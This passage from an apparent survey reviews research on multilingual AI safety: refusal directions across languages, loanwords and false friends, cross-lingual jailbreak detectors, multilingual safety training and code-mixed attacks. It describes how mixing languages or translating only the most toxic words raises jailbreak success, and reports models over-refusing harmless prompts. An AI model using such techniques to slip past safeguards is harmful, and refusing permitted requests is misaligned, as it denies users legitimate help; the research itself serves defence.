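| Direction taken from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
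| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The English direction controls refusal in all four languages, but the Bashkir direction does not control it even in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that a direction transfers only if it comes from a language in which the model is at least partly safety-aligned, meaning it refuses harmful requests fairly reliably. This conclusion seems slightly too strong, because the Tajik direction had a sizeable effect in Belarusian.

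Thin coverage would explain this pattern. A model that almost never refuses in Bashkir provides few examples for computing a refusal direction, so the result may be mostly noise. Belarusian also has few resources, but it is closely related to Russian, so the model may benefit from Russian training text. But the experiment covers only one model, and Ivanova relied on Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the machine translations. The choice of layer may also hide some of the overlap. Ivanova used layer 30 throughout, where the Bashkir direction is nearly at right angles to the English one, but the two are more alike at layers 35 to 40.

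Bashkir also has many Russian loanwords. One of the translated prompts contains *героин*, "heroin", spelled as in Russian with a Bashkir ending. Wang and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5 7B answered only 9.6% of harmful prompts in Russian. If Russian harm words were enough to cause refusals, the same words should have caused more refusals in Bashkir, where the compliance rate was 87.9%. These results suggest, but do not show, that familiar word forms offer little protection when the model knows little of the surrounding language. Ivanova did not count the loanwords or test them separately, and a Bashkir ending may change how the tokenizer splits a word.

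### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to distinguish these explanations in three models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages that each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, 78.9% in languages between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in languages below 0.1%.

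The team computed a harmfulness direction *v* from the ten best-covered languages and gave each prompt a score:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

where *h*(*x*) is the model's activation at the end of prompt *x*. They then calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Most languages scored above 0.85, including some in which the model rarely refused. The models still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but in thinly covered languages the harmful prompts had lower scores and were less likely to reach the range in which the model refuses.

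A correction based on this finding worked fairly well. The team trained a small classifier on the model's activations and adjusted its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. During generation, they added the harmfulness direction when the classifier judged a prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. Across six low-resource languages, the average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. To improve this much from so few examples, the model must already have had a usable representation of harm in those languages.

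However, in two-thirds of Qwen2.5 7B's remaining failures, the classifier identified the prompt as harmful but the added direction still did not produce a refusal. A possible reason comes from results on Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts". Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts per layer whose use was most closely related to harm in each language. The overlap between the English and Indian-language lists (the experts on both lists as a share of those on either) was 0.43 in the middle of the network but only 0.03 in the last layer. This model seems to recognise harm in largely the same way across the languages but to produce refusals in a more language-specific way.

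Kompella and Mahajan also showed that the common part affects behaviour. They added the harm direction in layer 10 each time the model generated a token. The model then refused 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests that it had answered before, but only 4% of the harmless ones. When they added a random direction of the same size instead, the model refused only about 13% of those harmful requests.

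Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report much less sharing. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English refusal direction reappears in each language's own difference between harmful and harmless prompts:

retained share = (*r*English · *r*language) / (*r*English · *r*English) × 100%

The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in several of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

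These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Amharic and found harm recognisable in every language. For Amharic in Llama, Oppong and colleagues report a retained share of −7%, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on the English direction than harmless ones. The two teams used different prompts and layers. Aziz and colleagues also pooled ten languages to get their direction and took their harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions, so the direction may partly reflect topic or style instead of harm. On the other hand, they chose the layer in each model where removing the direction reduced refusal most, while Oppong and colleagues report their main results for layer 16 throughout.

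The amount of coverage may explain some of the disagreement. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark with a study of three models' internals, found that the main refusal direction works across languages but has almost no effect in the least-covered group. In the lowest-resource languages, the models' ability to tell harmful from harmless prompts falls towards chance. With moderately thin coverage, a model might therefore recognise harm too weakly to refuse, and with very thin coverage it might not recognise harm at all.

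Oppong and colleagues also had native speakers rewrite literal translations in more natural local wording. The average differences for the two versions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. These similarities may understate the effect of local wording, because both differences subtract the same harmless average, which makes them more alike. Averaging over many prompts would also hide a large error on a few prompts with one misunderstood word.

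### Shared vocabulary and false friends

All this evidence concerns whole requests. Kallini and colleagues came closer to the level of words in an experiment with shared vocabularies, although they did not test safety. They paired English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, and trained four small models for each pair. The models differed in which tokens the two languages shared: every token that occurred in both, none, only those with similar meanings in both, or only those with dissimilar meanings.

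To sort the tokens, the team took 100 occurrences of each one in each language and averaged its contextual embeddings from an existing multilingual model. They ranked the tokens by the cosine similarity between the two averages and split the list in half. Only the choice of which tokens had a common entry changed, while the training text and its tokenization stayed the same.

The team then trained the models further on English examples of two tasks and tested them in the other language. This resembles safety training that uses mostly English examples. On XNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. These are the accuracies in the second language:

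| Language | All tokens shared | Similar meanings only | Dissimilar meanings only | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

XQuAD tests whether models can find the answer to a question in a passage. Sharing all tokens gave an F1 of 0.53 in Spanish and 0.30 in Arabic, while sharing none gave 0.07 and 0.06. Sharing only tokens with dissimilar meanings worked almost as well as full sharing in Spanish (0.52), but not in Arabic (0.09).

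These results support the view in one respect. When the languages shared all their tokens, as they do in ordinary multilingual models, the models represented a token more similarly across languages if its meanings there were similar than if they were different. The models therefore learned that some words differ in meaning between languages even when they are spelled the same.

But the results also show that the shared representation depends partly on shared word forms. Without any common tokens, what the models learned in English barely carried over. In Chinese and Arabic, the shared tokens with similar meanings were often English words that writers had mixed into their text. Borrowed words that keep their meaning may therefore help a model connect two languages, which is some reason for it to treat other borrowed words as having kept their meaning too.

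In the models that shared only tokens with dissimilar meanings, a shared entry could pull unrelated meanings together. For Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, these tokens had more similar representations across the two languages than tokens that had similar meanings but separate entries. For Spanish and German, both groups of tokens had about equally similar representations across the two languages. Kallini and colleagues suggest that more distant languages offer less context to counteract the effect of a shared entry.

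Better average transfer therefore does not show that a model reads any particular false friend correctly. Suppose a false friend appears in one of every 200 test items and the model misreads it every time. Many of these misreadings would not change the answer, so accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point, far less than the 30 points or so that Spanish and German gain from a shared vocabulary.

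The tokens with dissimilar meanings are the lower half of a ranking, not a list of false friends. They make up as much as 80% of the running text, so most must be common words and word fragments. To find out whether a model understands German *Gift*, researchers have to test it on sentences containing the word, as studies of false-friend comprehension do.

### Detecting attacks by their similarity in meaning

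If equivalent sentences have similar representations in every language, a list of known attacks in English should be enough to catch their translations. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built such a detector from 13,811 English attack prompts. A multilingual embedding model turns each of them into a list of numbers that represents the whole text. The detector does the same for a new prompt *x* and takes its highest cosine similarity with any entry *c* in the list *C*:

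*s*(*x*) = max over *c* in *C* of cos(*f*(*x*), *c*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the embedding of the new prompt. The detector blocks the prompt if *s*(*x*) reaches a threshold, and it needs no training in the user's language.

The detector worked well on attacks that follow familiar templates. On one such set, the AUC was 0.99 in English and 0.85 to 0.88 after translation into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. With a threshold meant to keep false positives at or below 1%, it caught 92% of the English attacks and 79% to 88% of the translated ones. Much of the similarity between attacks evidently survives translation into languages with a different script.

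On two sets of more varied harmful prompts, the AUC was only about 0.59 to 0.70 in the translated languages. It was about 0.62 in English on both sets, so language did not cause the drop. A harmful request that resembles nothing on the list gets a low score in any language. On the hardest set, the detector caught only 3% to 6% of harmful prompts at the strict threshold.

Texts with similar meanings can also differ in how harmful they are. A Filipino newspaper report about a *salvaging* and a threat to *salvage* someone share most of their subject matter, so a good embedding model might place them close together. The detector would then tend to flag both or pass both.

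Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, trained a detector to group attacks by intention across 11 languages and to separate them from harmless prompts. It reached an F1 of 0.985, and 0.971 on average in languages it had not seen in training, which is strong evidence that attack detection can transfer across languages. However, the training prompts were translated from English, and the team kept only translations that matched the original when translated back. The training data is therefore unlikely to include prompts whose harm depends on a local meaning of an English word.

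### Safety training with templates

If safety follows shared meaning, training a model to refuse in some languages should also make it safer in others. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested this on a large scale in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They had a language model take harmful English prompts and replace the words that made them harmful with labelled gaps, such as one for an illegal substance. The model then translated each template and filled its gaps in the new language. Depending on the fillings, the same template could produce a harmful prompt, a harmless one, or a harmful one that named local groups, events or institutions.

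The training set covered 44 languages, including English, and the test set covered 60. The team first trained models on example refusals and helpful answers, then on pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows the share of translated harmful prompts that the models answered harmfully and the share of matched harmless prompts that they refused, before and after both rounds of training. All figures exclude English.

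| Model | Harmful answers, 43 training languages | Harmful answers, 16 held-out languages | Refusals of matched harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |

The models improved almost as much in the held-out languages as in the training languages, which they cannot have done by memorising refusals to particular words in each language. But some held-out languages have close relatives in the training set. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Apertus's rate of harmful answers in it fell from 10.1% to 0.9%. In Hausa, the rate fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%, and Hausa was also Llama's weakest held-out language after training. This roughly fits the thin-coverage account.

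Training on English examples alone is probably not the best way to achieve such transfer. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), models trained only on text in well-covered languages did consistently worse on two safety benchmarks than models also trained on text in less-covered ones.

The matched harmless prompts have the same frame as the harmful ones, so a model can tell them apart only by what fills the frame. Outside English, Olmo refused 2.7% of the harmless prompts before training, 28.4% after the first round and 19.8% after the second. Olmo may have learned to react to the frame, which would be a response to form rather than meaning, even though it transfers between languages. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels.

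The local fillings are the part of the study most relevant to single words. Generic and local fillings produced harmful answers about equally often when the rest of the wording stayed the same. But of the requests that failed with at least one kind of filling, only 40% to 45% failed with both, so the choice of filling matters for individual prompts even though it hardly changes the average. This counts against the claim that failures depend only on how well a model knows a language as a whole. It is consistent with a narrower claim, that the model also has to know the particular word or name. However, the fillings were mostly names and ordinary terms, and the study did not test borrowed words with shifted meanings.

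### What the view predicts for *Shooting* and *salvage*

Thin coverage in the training data can explain almost any failure after the fact, so the view makes firm predictions only if researchers measure coverage independently. A language's share of Common Crawl is a rough measure of its overall coverage. For a borrowed word, a better measure would be how often it appears in the recipient language with its local meaning.

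The view predicts little over-refusal for words that are harmful in the donor language but harmless in the recipient language, as long as the local meaning is common. German is well covered and *Shooting* is an everyday word for a photo session, so a model should treat a question about what to wear to a *Shooting* like one that uses a German expression instead. Script should not matter either. A model that can handle Korean should accept *fighting!* as a cheer in Korean or Latin letters. Over-refusal should appear mainly with rare borrowings, and even then the surrounding words may show that the request is harmless. In thinly covered languages, the lower harm scores that Aziz and colleagues found should make over-refusal less common, although Qwen2.5 7B refused 40% of harmless prompts in Yoruba.

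When a harmless word takes on a harmful meaning in the language that borrows it, a model should recognise the harm if its training text includes enough examples of the local use. *Eve-teasing* has long appeared in Indian newspapers, many of them in English, so models should usually understand it. The Philippine meaning of *salvage* is rare compared with the ordinary English one, so the view predicts that models will miss it more often, and that they will do better as they see more Philippine text.

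Comparing *salvage* with a native Filipino word for the same kind of killing could distinguish the two views, if the native word were as rare in the training text as *salvage* is in its Philippine sense. The shared-meaning view predicts that models would miss the two words about equally often, while the word-form view predicts more misses for *salvage* because it is spelled like a harmless English word.

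## Do models know what a borrowed word means locally?

A model that takes *salvage* to mean "rescue" cannot apply a rule against helping with killings to the word. If it knows that the word means killing in the Philippines and helps anyway, its safety behaviour is at fault. The same applies to over-refusal. A model that correctly explains a German *Shooting* as a photo session, but refuses to suggest an outfit for one, must be reacting to something other than the local meaning. Tests of what models know about local meanings can therefore show which failures each of the two views has to explain.

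A wrong answer about a word's meaning is harder to interpret than a right one, because either sparse training data or a misleading spelling could cause it. A model may also define a word correctly when asked but misread it in a sentence. Most available tests use false friends, many of which are not loanwords, so the results apply to shifted loanwords only by analogy.

### StingrayBench

*Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark of whether language models can tell such meanings apart across languages. The title comes from *selamat pagi*, which means "good morning" in Indonesian but "thank you, stingray" in Tagalog. The benchmark, StingrayBench, has 705 items from four language pairs: English–German, Indonesian–Malay, Indonesian–Tagalog and Chinese–Japanese. Of these, 446 are false friends and 259 are "true cognates", the team's term for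 lookalike words that share a meaning.

Native speakers wrote the sentences. For *pagi*, which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog, an Indonesian speaker wrote a sentence meaning "This morning, I feel so happy". A Tagalog speaker translated it, then replaced *umaga* ("morning") with *pagi*. The resulting Tagalog sentence oddly refers to today's stingray.

The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, a model is given the sentences in both languages and chooses the more appropriate one or answers that both are appropriate. In the second, it is given one sentence and classifies its use of the word as correct or incorrect. Guessing would be right a third of the time in the first task and half the time in the second.

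Some of the false friends are loanwords. *Polisi* means "police" in Indonesian, from Dutch *politie*, and "policy" in Malay, from English. Neither meaning had to shift, because the two words came from different languages and happened to take the same form. A model could know Dutch and English perfectly and still misread *polisi* if it did not know which of them the word came from. The benchmark also includes partial matches such as *pelatih*, which means "trainer" in both Indonesian and Malay but can also mean "trainee" in Malay.

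Cahyawijaya and colleagues summarise a model's results for each language pair with two scores. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are its accuracies in the two languages, the comprehension score is

comprehension = √(*a*₁² + *a*₂²) / √2

and the bias score is

bias = (*θ* − 45°) / 45°, where *θ* = arctan(*a*₂ / *a*₁)

The bias score ranges from −1, for a model that succeeds only in the first language, to 1, for a model that succeeds only in the second. A score of 0 means the model is equally accurate in both languages.

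Suppose a model is always right in the first language and always wrong in the second. Its comprehension score is √(1² + 0²) / √2 = 1 / √2, or about 71%, and its bias is −1. A plain average would give it 50%. A model with 71% accuracy in both languages would get the same comprehension score but a bias of 0. Readers need both numbers because a model that knew every English sense and no Filipino one would seem fairly competent by its comprehension score alone, yet it would misread *salvage* whenever the word was used in its Filipino sense.

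Several of the larger models, including GPT-4o mini and the 35-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, scored 90% or more on true cognates, but most models were close to guessing on false friends. Their bias on false friends was low, but a model that guesses in both languages will also show little bias.

The higher scores on true cognates probably overstate the models' knowledge of those words. In the second task, every sentence with a true cognate is correct and about half of those with false friends are wrong, so a model that marked every sentence correct would score 100% on true cognates and about 50% on false friends. The result does show that the models often accepted sentences that used a word in its foreign sense.

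Most models did best with false friends in English and German, which fits the idea that coverage matters. The results for Malay and Tagalog fit it less well. Malay makes up 0.21% of mC4, a large collection of web text, and Tagalog only 0.03%, yet models tended to do worse on Indonesian–Malay than on Indonesian–Tagalog. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on Indonesian–Malay. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suspect that the two languages are so alike that a Malay sentence contains few words that would steer a model away from the Indonesian meaning.

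*Salvage* in Philippine English poses much the same difficulty, since nearly every other word in the sentence has its usual English meaning. *Shooting* should be easier, because the surrounding German gives the model plenty of clues.

### Newer results

Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, tested five small open models on English words paired with Spanish, French or German words. They first asked the models whether the two words in a pair had the same meaning. Four models relied heavily on spelling. When the two words were spelled identically, these four judged every pair with the same meaning correctly, but got fewer than 10% right when the meanings differed, as with English *gift* and German *Gift*. The fifth model, BLOOMZ, tended to answer "different" whatever the words were.

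In a second task, the models received a single word, the name of its language and two definitions. For a false friend, the wrong definition was the word's meaning in the other language. False friends were no harder than other words, though the models did poorly on both. The best model, Llama 3.1, chose the right definition about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Success in one task did not correlate with success in the other. A model might therefore label *gift* and *Gift* as having the same meaning and still choose "poison" for the German word.

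The second task is more relevant to safety, because a moderation system has to interpret the word it is given but doesn't need to compare that word with its English lookalike.

More recent models do better, but they still have trouble with false friends. Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni (2026), in *When Similar Means Different*, built a benchmark of 1,858 Arabic–Hebrew word pairs. It contains 858 true cognates, 364 false friends and 636 loanwords that both languages took from elsewhere, such as the word for sushi. One pair of false friends is the Arabic word for meat and the Hebrew word for bread, which come from the same Semitic root.

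In the more relevant of its two tasks, a model sees an Arabic and a Hebrew sentence and decides whether only the Arabic one makes sense, only the Hebrew one does, or both do. For false friends, an annotator had put the lookalike word into one of the sentences in place of the correct one. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | True cognates | Loanwords | False friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 83% | 8% |
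| GPT-4o | 95% | 93% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 92% | 94% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 90% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91% | 89% | 58% |

"Both" is always the right answer for cognates and loanwords, and never for false friends. Llama 3.3's results are close to those of a model that answers "both" every time. GPT-5.4 seems to have made real progress over GPT-4o, since it was 22 points more accurate on false friends and only 3 to 6 points less accurate on cognates and loanwords. It still got about four in ten false friends wrong, even though the annotators had removed any words that were not in common use in both languages.

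The high scores on loanwords don't show that models understand shifted meanings. Annotators kept a loanword only if it had the same meaning in Arabic and Hebrew, so the benchmark has no category for loanwords whose meanings have diverged. Its loanwords are much more like *buterbrod* than *salvage* in the earlier table of harmful and harmless senses.

When Liang and colleagues converted both languages to Latin letters, as many people do when typing, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on this task fell from 79% to about 24%, which is worse than guessing. Adding vowel marks, which leaves the script unchanged, also reduced accuracy, to 33%. Gemma 4's accuracy fell similarly, and it began to favour the Hebrew sentence when the text had vowel marks and the Arabic one when it was in Latin letters. Unusual spelling apparently changed how the models chose between the answers, so the drop in accuracy is a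 poor measure of how many word meanings they lost.

*Doppelganger-JC* tested models on words that are written with the same characters in Japanese and Chinese but have entirely different meanings. The models did much worse than people at explaining, interpreting and translating these words. The models tended to give a word its meaning in whichever language they understood better, an error the paper calls the "homograph shortcut". For an English loanword, that language would be English for most models.

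In all of these sentence tests, a model may accept an odd sentence even though it has learned the word's local sense. A person who reads that someone ate a bread stew might likewise guess that the writer meant meat and let the sentence pass. Safety systems, by contrast, usually process sentences that use the word correctly in its local sense. A model that tends to accept foreign senses is more likely to misread these sentences, but its error rate could be much lower than on the deliberately odd ones.

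### English meanings in words that do not look English

A model can also give a word an extra meaning from its English translation, even when the two words are spelled differently. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) give the example of a model that wrote a French sentence in which trees were tied together with *cravates* ("neckties"). English *tie* can also mean something that fastens, but French *cravate* can't.

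To measure how often this happens, the team chose the 100 English words with the most senses in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. GPT-4o translated them into nine languages. Sixteen models then had to list five different meanings for each translated word, with three example sentences for each meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the meanings against dictionary entries for the language in question. The "spilling rate" is the share of meanings that it rejected:

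spilling rate = rejected meanings / all meanings listed

The average rate ranged from 20% for Apertus 70B to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B. To find out where the wrong meanings came from, Badanin and colleagues checked those produced by Llama models against an English dictionary. About 70% were valid in English.

These figures do not measure how often a model misreads a word in ordinary text. Models had to give five meanings for every word, so a model that correctly gave both senses of a two-sense word still had to invent three more. The 70% figure may also exaggerate the role of English. The test words came from English words with unusually many senses, so some wrong meanings would match an English dictionary by coincidence, and the team did not estimate how many. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with native speakers about 77% of the time.

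The finding still matters to the argument between the two views because *cravate* looks nothing like *tie*, so shared spelling cannot have carried the extra meaning across. The extra meaning is easier to explain if the model represents both words in much the same way and that common representation leans towards English. The shared-meaning view therefore also gives a reason to expect donor-language readings, which may persist when the script changes. A model might give Russian митинг the English meaning of *meeting* because it has learned that the two words are related, even though they have no letters in common.

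It is unknown whether that happens with loanwords. The team told GPT-4o not to use katakana, the script Japanese writers usually use for foreign loanwords, because those words would have confused the analysis.

Coverage only partly explains the differences between languages. Across the 16 models, the rates average about 19% in German, 32% in Hindi and 41% in Spanish. Thin coverage would explain why the rate is higher in Hindi than in German, but models have seen a great deal of Spanish. Badanin and colleagues suggest that the Spanish training text or dictionary may have been worse, or that modern Spanish may have borrowed more meanings from English. If the last explanation is right, some of the supposed errors are semantic loans that the dictionary had not yet recorded.

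### One vocabulary entry or two

If a shared spelling causes trouble, developers could give the word a separate vocabulary entry in each language. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* tested this in small Dutch–English models. The researchers compiled 2,806 "friends", which are cognates and loanwords with the same meaning in both languages, and 511 false friends, such as *brand*, Dutch for "fire". They then trained four models. In the first, every lookalike word had one entry shared by both languages. In the second, only the friends shared entries, and in the third, only the false friends did. The fourth had separate entries for almost everything except names and punctuation.

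Each model learned from about 400 million tokens, three-quarters of them Dutch. The researchers then measured how strongly it expected a given word *w* at a particular point in a sentence, using a quantity called surprisal:

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *p*(*w* | the preceding words)

A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3, and less likely words have higher surprisal. The false-friend test used 32 Dutch sentences, each of which could continue with either a false friend or a purely Dutch word of similar length and frequency.

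The models gave false friends with a shared entry a higher probability than purely Dutch words. With separate entries, there was no significant difference. Bilingual people read false friends either more slowly than other words or at the same speed, so the models with shared entries behaved differently from human readers. The higher probability seems to come mainly from word frequency. A model trained on *brand* in English sentences as well as Dutch ones gives it a higher probability, even in a Dutch sentence where it means "fire". Once the researchers accounted for each word's frequency in both languages, the difference between false friends and Dutch words was no longer statistically significant.

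This is a real effect of word form, because English uses of the spelling changed how the model handled Dutch text. It does not show that the model misinterpreted the Dutch word. Surprisal measures how improbable a form is under the model, and a model could give *brand* a high probability because of its English uses and still interpret it as a fire. The models' representations of Dutch and English contexts were also well separated in all four conditions, so the models had the information needed to choose the right language.

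Separate entries would be an awkward remedy in practice. The researchers had to label the words by hand, and Kallini and colleagues found that models with no shared vocabulary transfer far less between languages. The labels also cannot handle words that belong in both groups, such as Dutch *monster*, which has the English meaning but can also mean "sample". The researchers left such words out of their lists. Many loanwords with a shifted meaning probably belong in both groups, because the original sense often survives beside the new one.

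### Identifying a loanword

A separate question is whether models can recognise that a word is borrowed at all. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* tested this with ConLoan, a dataset of sentences in Chinese, French, German, Greek, Icelandic, Italian, Northern Kurdish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Annotators marked the loanwords and wrote a second version of each sentence with native replacements. In one Portuguese sentence, for example, they replaced *franchise* with *franquia*.

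The average F1 score was 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.23 for Llama 3 8B. Explaining what a loanword is did not help. The models scored 0.40 on average with no definition, 0.34 with a historical one and 0.37 with one based on whether monolingual speakers use the word.

Many errors came from confusing borrowing with code-mixing. Models labelled the English word *really* in a Kurdish sentence as a loanword, although it was only a brief switch into English. With the usage-based definition, they made the opposite error and did not label *deal* in a French sentence as a loanword, although French speakers commonly use it. They also mistook names such as NASA for loanwords.

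The task itself may be part of the difficulty, since even linguists disagree about what counts as borrowing. Models can still learn the annotators' conventions. XLM-RoBERTa large, an older and much smaller kind of model, reached an F1 of 0.85 after training on part of the dataset.

A poor score for identifying loanwords is weak evidence about whether a model knows their local meanings. GPT-4.1 was tested in both this study and the one on concept spilling, so a rough comparison is possible. German was its worst language for identifying loanwords, with an F1 of 0.14. But when it listed the meanings of German words, its spilling rate was 17%, better than in seven of the other eight languages. The two studies used different words, so this only suggests that identifying loanwords and knowing their local meanings are largely separate abilities.

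Only knowledge of the local meaning matters directly for safety. Labelling *salvage* as an English loan in a Filipino sentence would give a system no information that the word refers to a killing, and might even make the system more likely to look up the English sense. Identifying loanwords is more useful to researchers, who could run a trained detector over large amounts of text to find candidates for a test.

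### What nobody has measured about harmful meanings

None of these studies reports results separately for harmful meanings. Their accuracy figures are averages over words for things like mornings, meat and neckties, so a model that scores 58% on false friends could do much better or much worse on those with a violent or sexual local meaning. Tests of how well models understand Bangla slurs are more relevant, but they belong with the evidence on moderation systems.

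Harmful local meanings may be harder for models to learn than harmless ones. Speakers may use them mainly in conversation and on social media, and dictionaries are slow to record such usage. If developers filter violent or sexual text out of the training data, they may also remove many examples of the local sense. But a word like *salvage* also appears in news reports and human rights documents, often with an explanation, and a few clear explanations may teach a model more than many casual uses.

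A model that refuses to define a slur may still know what it means, so counting refusals as wrong answers could underestimate what models know. Asking the model to choose between two neutral definitions, as Tanwar and colleagues did with ordinary words, should cause fewer refusals.

The larger gap is that no study has tested the same model on the same borrowed word for both knowledge and safety. Without such a test, it is unclear whether a harmful answer to a request about *salvaging* someone comes from ignorance of the word's local meaning or from weak safety training. The results for false friends make ignorance a serious possibility even in recent models, particularly where the local variety closely resembles standard English. Ignorance is less likely for *Shooting*, since German was among the models' better languages in both StingrayBench and the study of concept spilling.

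## In mixed-language prompts, does the single word or the mixture weaken refusal?

A prompt that mixes Bengali and English may contain one English word or a dozen. If a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers the mixed version, the cause may be one important word that has lost its effect, or the mixture as a whole. Which of these is the cause matters for borrowed words, because a loanword is often the only foreign-looking word in its sentence. If refusal weakens only when two languages are thoroughly mixed, a single loanword in a German sentence should have little effect on it.

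Several research groups have shown that mixing languages can get harmful requests past a model. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for code-mixed text, summarises work by Yoo and colleagues in which attacks succeeded more often as testers mixed in more languages, particularly low-resource ones. The guide's explanation is that mixing dilutes the words that keyword defences look for. This is the word-form view, but the higher success rate doesn't establish it, because a mixed prompt differs from an English one in much more than its harm words.

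### English mixed with ten languages

*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for separating the effect of the word from that of the mixture. The team mixed English with Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, using 814 general prompts and about 300 that referred to local cultures. They tested three small open models and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were harmful. The attack success rate was 9% in English and 69% for mixed prompts, and exceeded 90% in Arabic and Hindi contexts. They found similar effects with text from social media.

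Many of the published examples are prejudiced questions about a group of people, not requests for dangerous instructions. An answer to such a question is harmful if it goes along with the prejudice, which is harder to judge than whether an answer contains a recipe for a bomb. Native speakers checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels and disagreed with 16.7% of the Hindi ones and 20% of the Bengali ones. In one example, a model was asked in mixed Hindi and English about "parasites" in slums and replied that these areas suffer from poor hygiene and parasite infestations. The team counts this as harmful, but that looks doubtful because the model may have taken the word literally.

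Labelling errors of that size could hardly explain the gap between 9% and 69% unless GPT-4o judged mixed text much more strictly than English. This is possible, because the native speakers checked only mixed prompts, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

A bigger difficulty is that the two conditions differ in several ways. In the Bengali example, the mixed question has Bengali grammar and Bengali words in Latin letters, so both the script and the combination of languages are unusual. The language of the answers also differs, since the 9% is for English questions with English answers and the 69% is for mixed questions with mixed answers.

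### Which words the model relies on

Banerjee and colleagues looked for an explanation in the influence of individual words. An attribution method estimates how much each token in a prompt contributes to the model's output. The team ranked the tokens by their contribution and gave each a rank-inverse score, *RI*, which is highest for the most influential token. The "saliency drift" of a word *w* is the change in its score when the prompt becomes mixed:

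drift(*w*) = *RI*(*w*, mixed prompt) − *RI*(*w*, English prompt)

Suppose the score is 1 divided by the rank, and *destruction* is the second most influential token in an English prompt but the eighth in the mixed version. Its score falls from 1/2 to 1/8, a drift of −0.375.

The scores of the important words fell most for prompts that the models answered safely in English but harmfully in the mixed version. In a question about immigrants, for example, the scores of *immigrants* and *destruction* fell by 0.4 to 0.6 when the team mixed in Bengali. The scores changed much less when the answers to both versions were harmful or both were harmless.

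The mixed question kept *immigrants* and *destruction* in their English spelling. These spellings alone were not enough to make the model refuse, though it had declined the English version as prejudiced. This is further evidence against the crude version of the word-form view, which holds that an alarming word has the same effect wherever it appears.

It is less clear that the lower scores explain the harmful answers. A word's rank depends on the other tokens in the prompt, so if six pieces of Bengali words move ahead of *destruction*, it drops from second to eighth even if its own contribution is unchanged. Causation could also run the other way. A refusal and a compliant answer are different outputs, so different words may contribute to them, and the harm words might lose influence because the model is no longer writing a refusal.

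### Translating only the most toxic words

If mixing works by weakening the harm words, changing only those words should have much the same effect. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by comparing fully mixed questions with English questions in which they had translated a few selected words. To choose the words, they scored the toxicity *S* of a prompt *x* with an automatic tool, then deleted one word at a time and recorded the change:

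*δ*(*w*) = *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* without *w*)

A word with a high *δ* contributes a lot to the toxicity score. The team replaced between one and six of the highest-scoring words with translations and asked the model for a mixed-language answer. These are some of the attack success rates for Mistral, one of the three models:

| Question | Bengali | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mixed | 64% | 76% |
| English, most toxic word translated | 28% | 51% |
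| English, two most toxic words translated | 18% | 39% |

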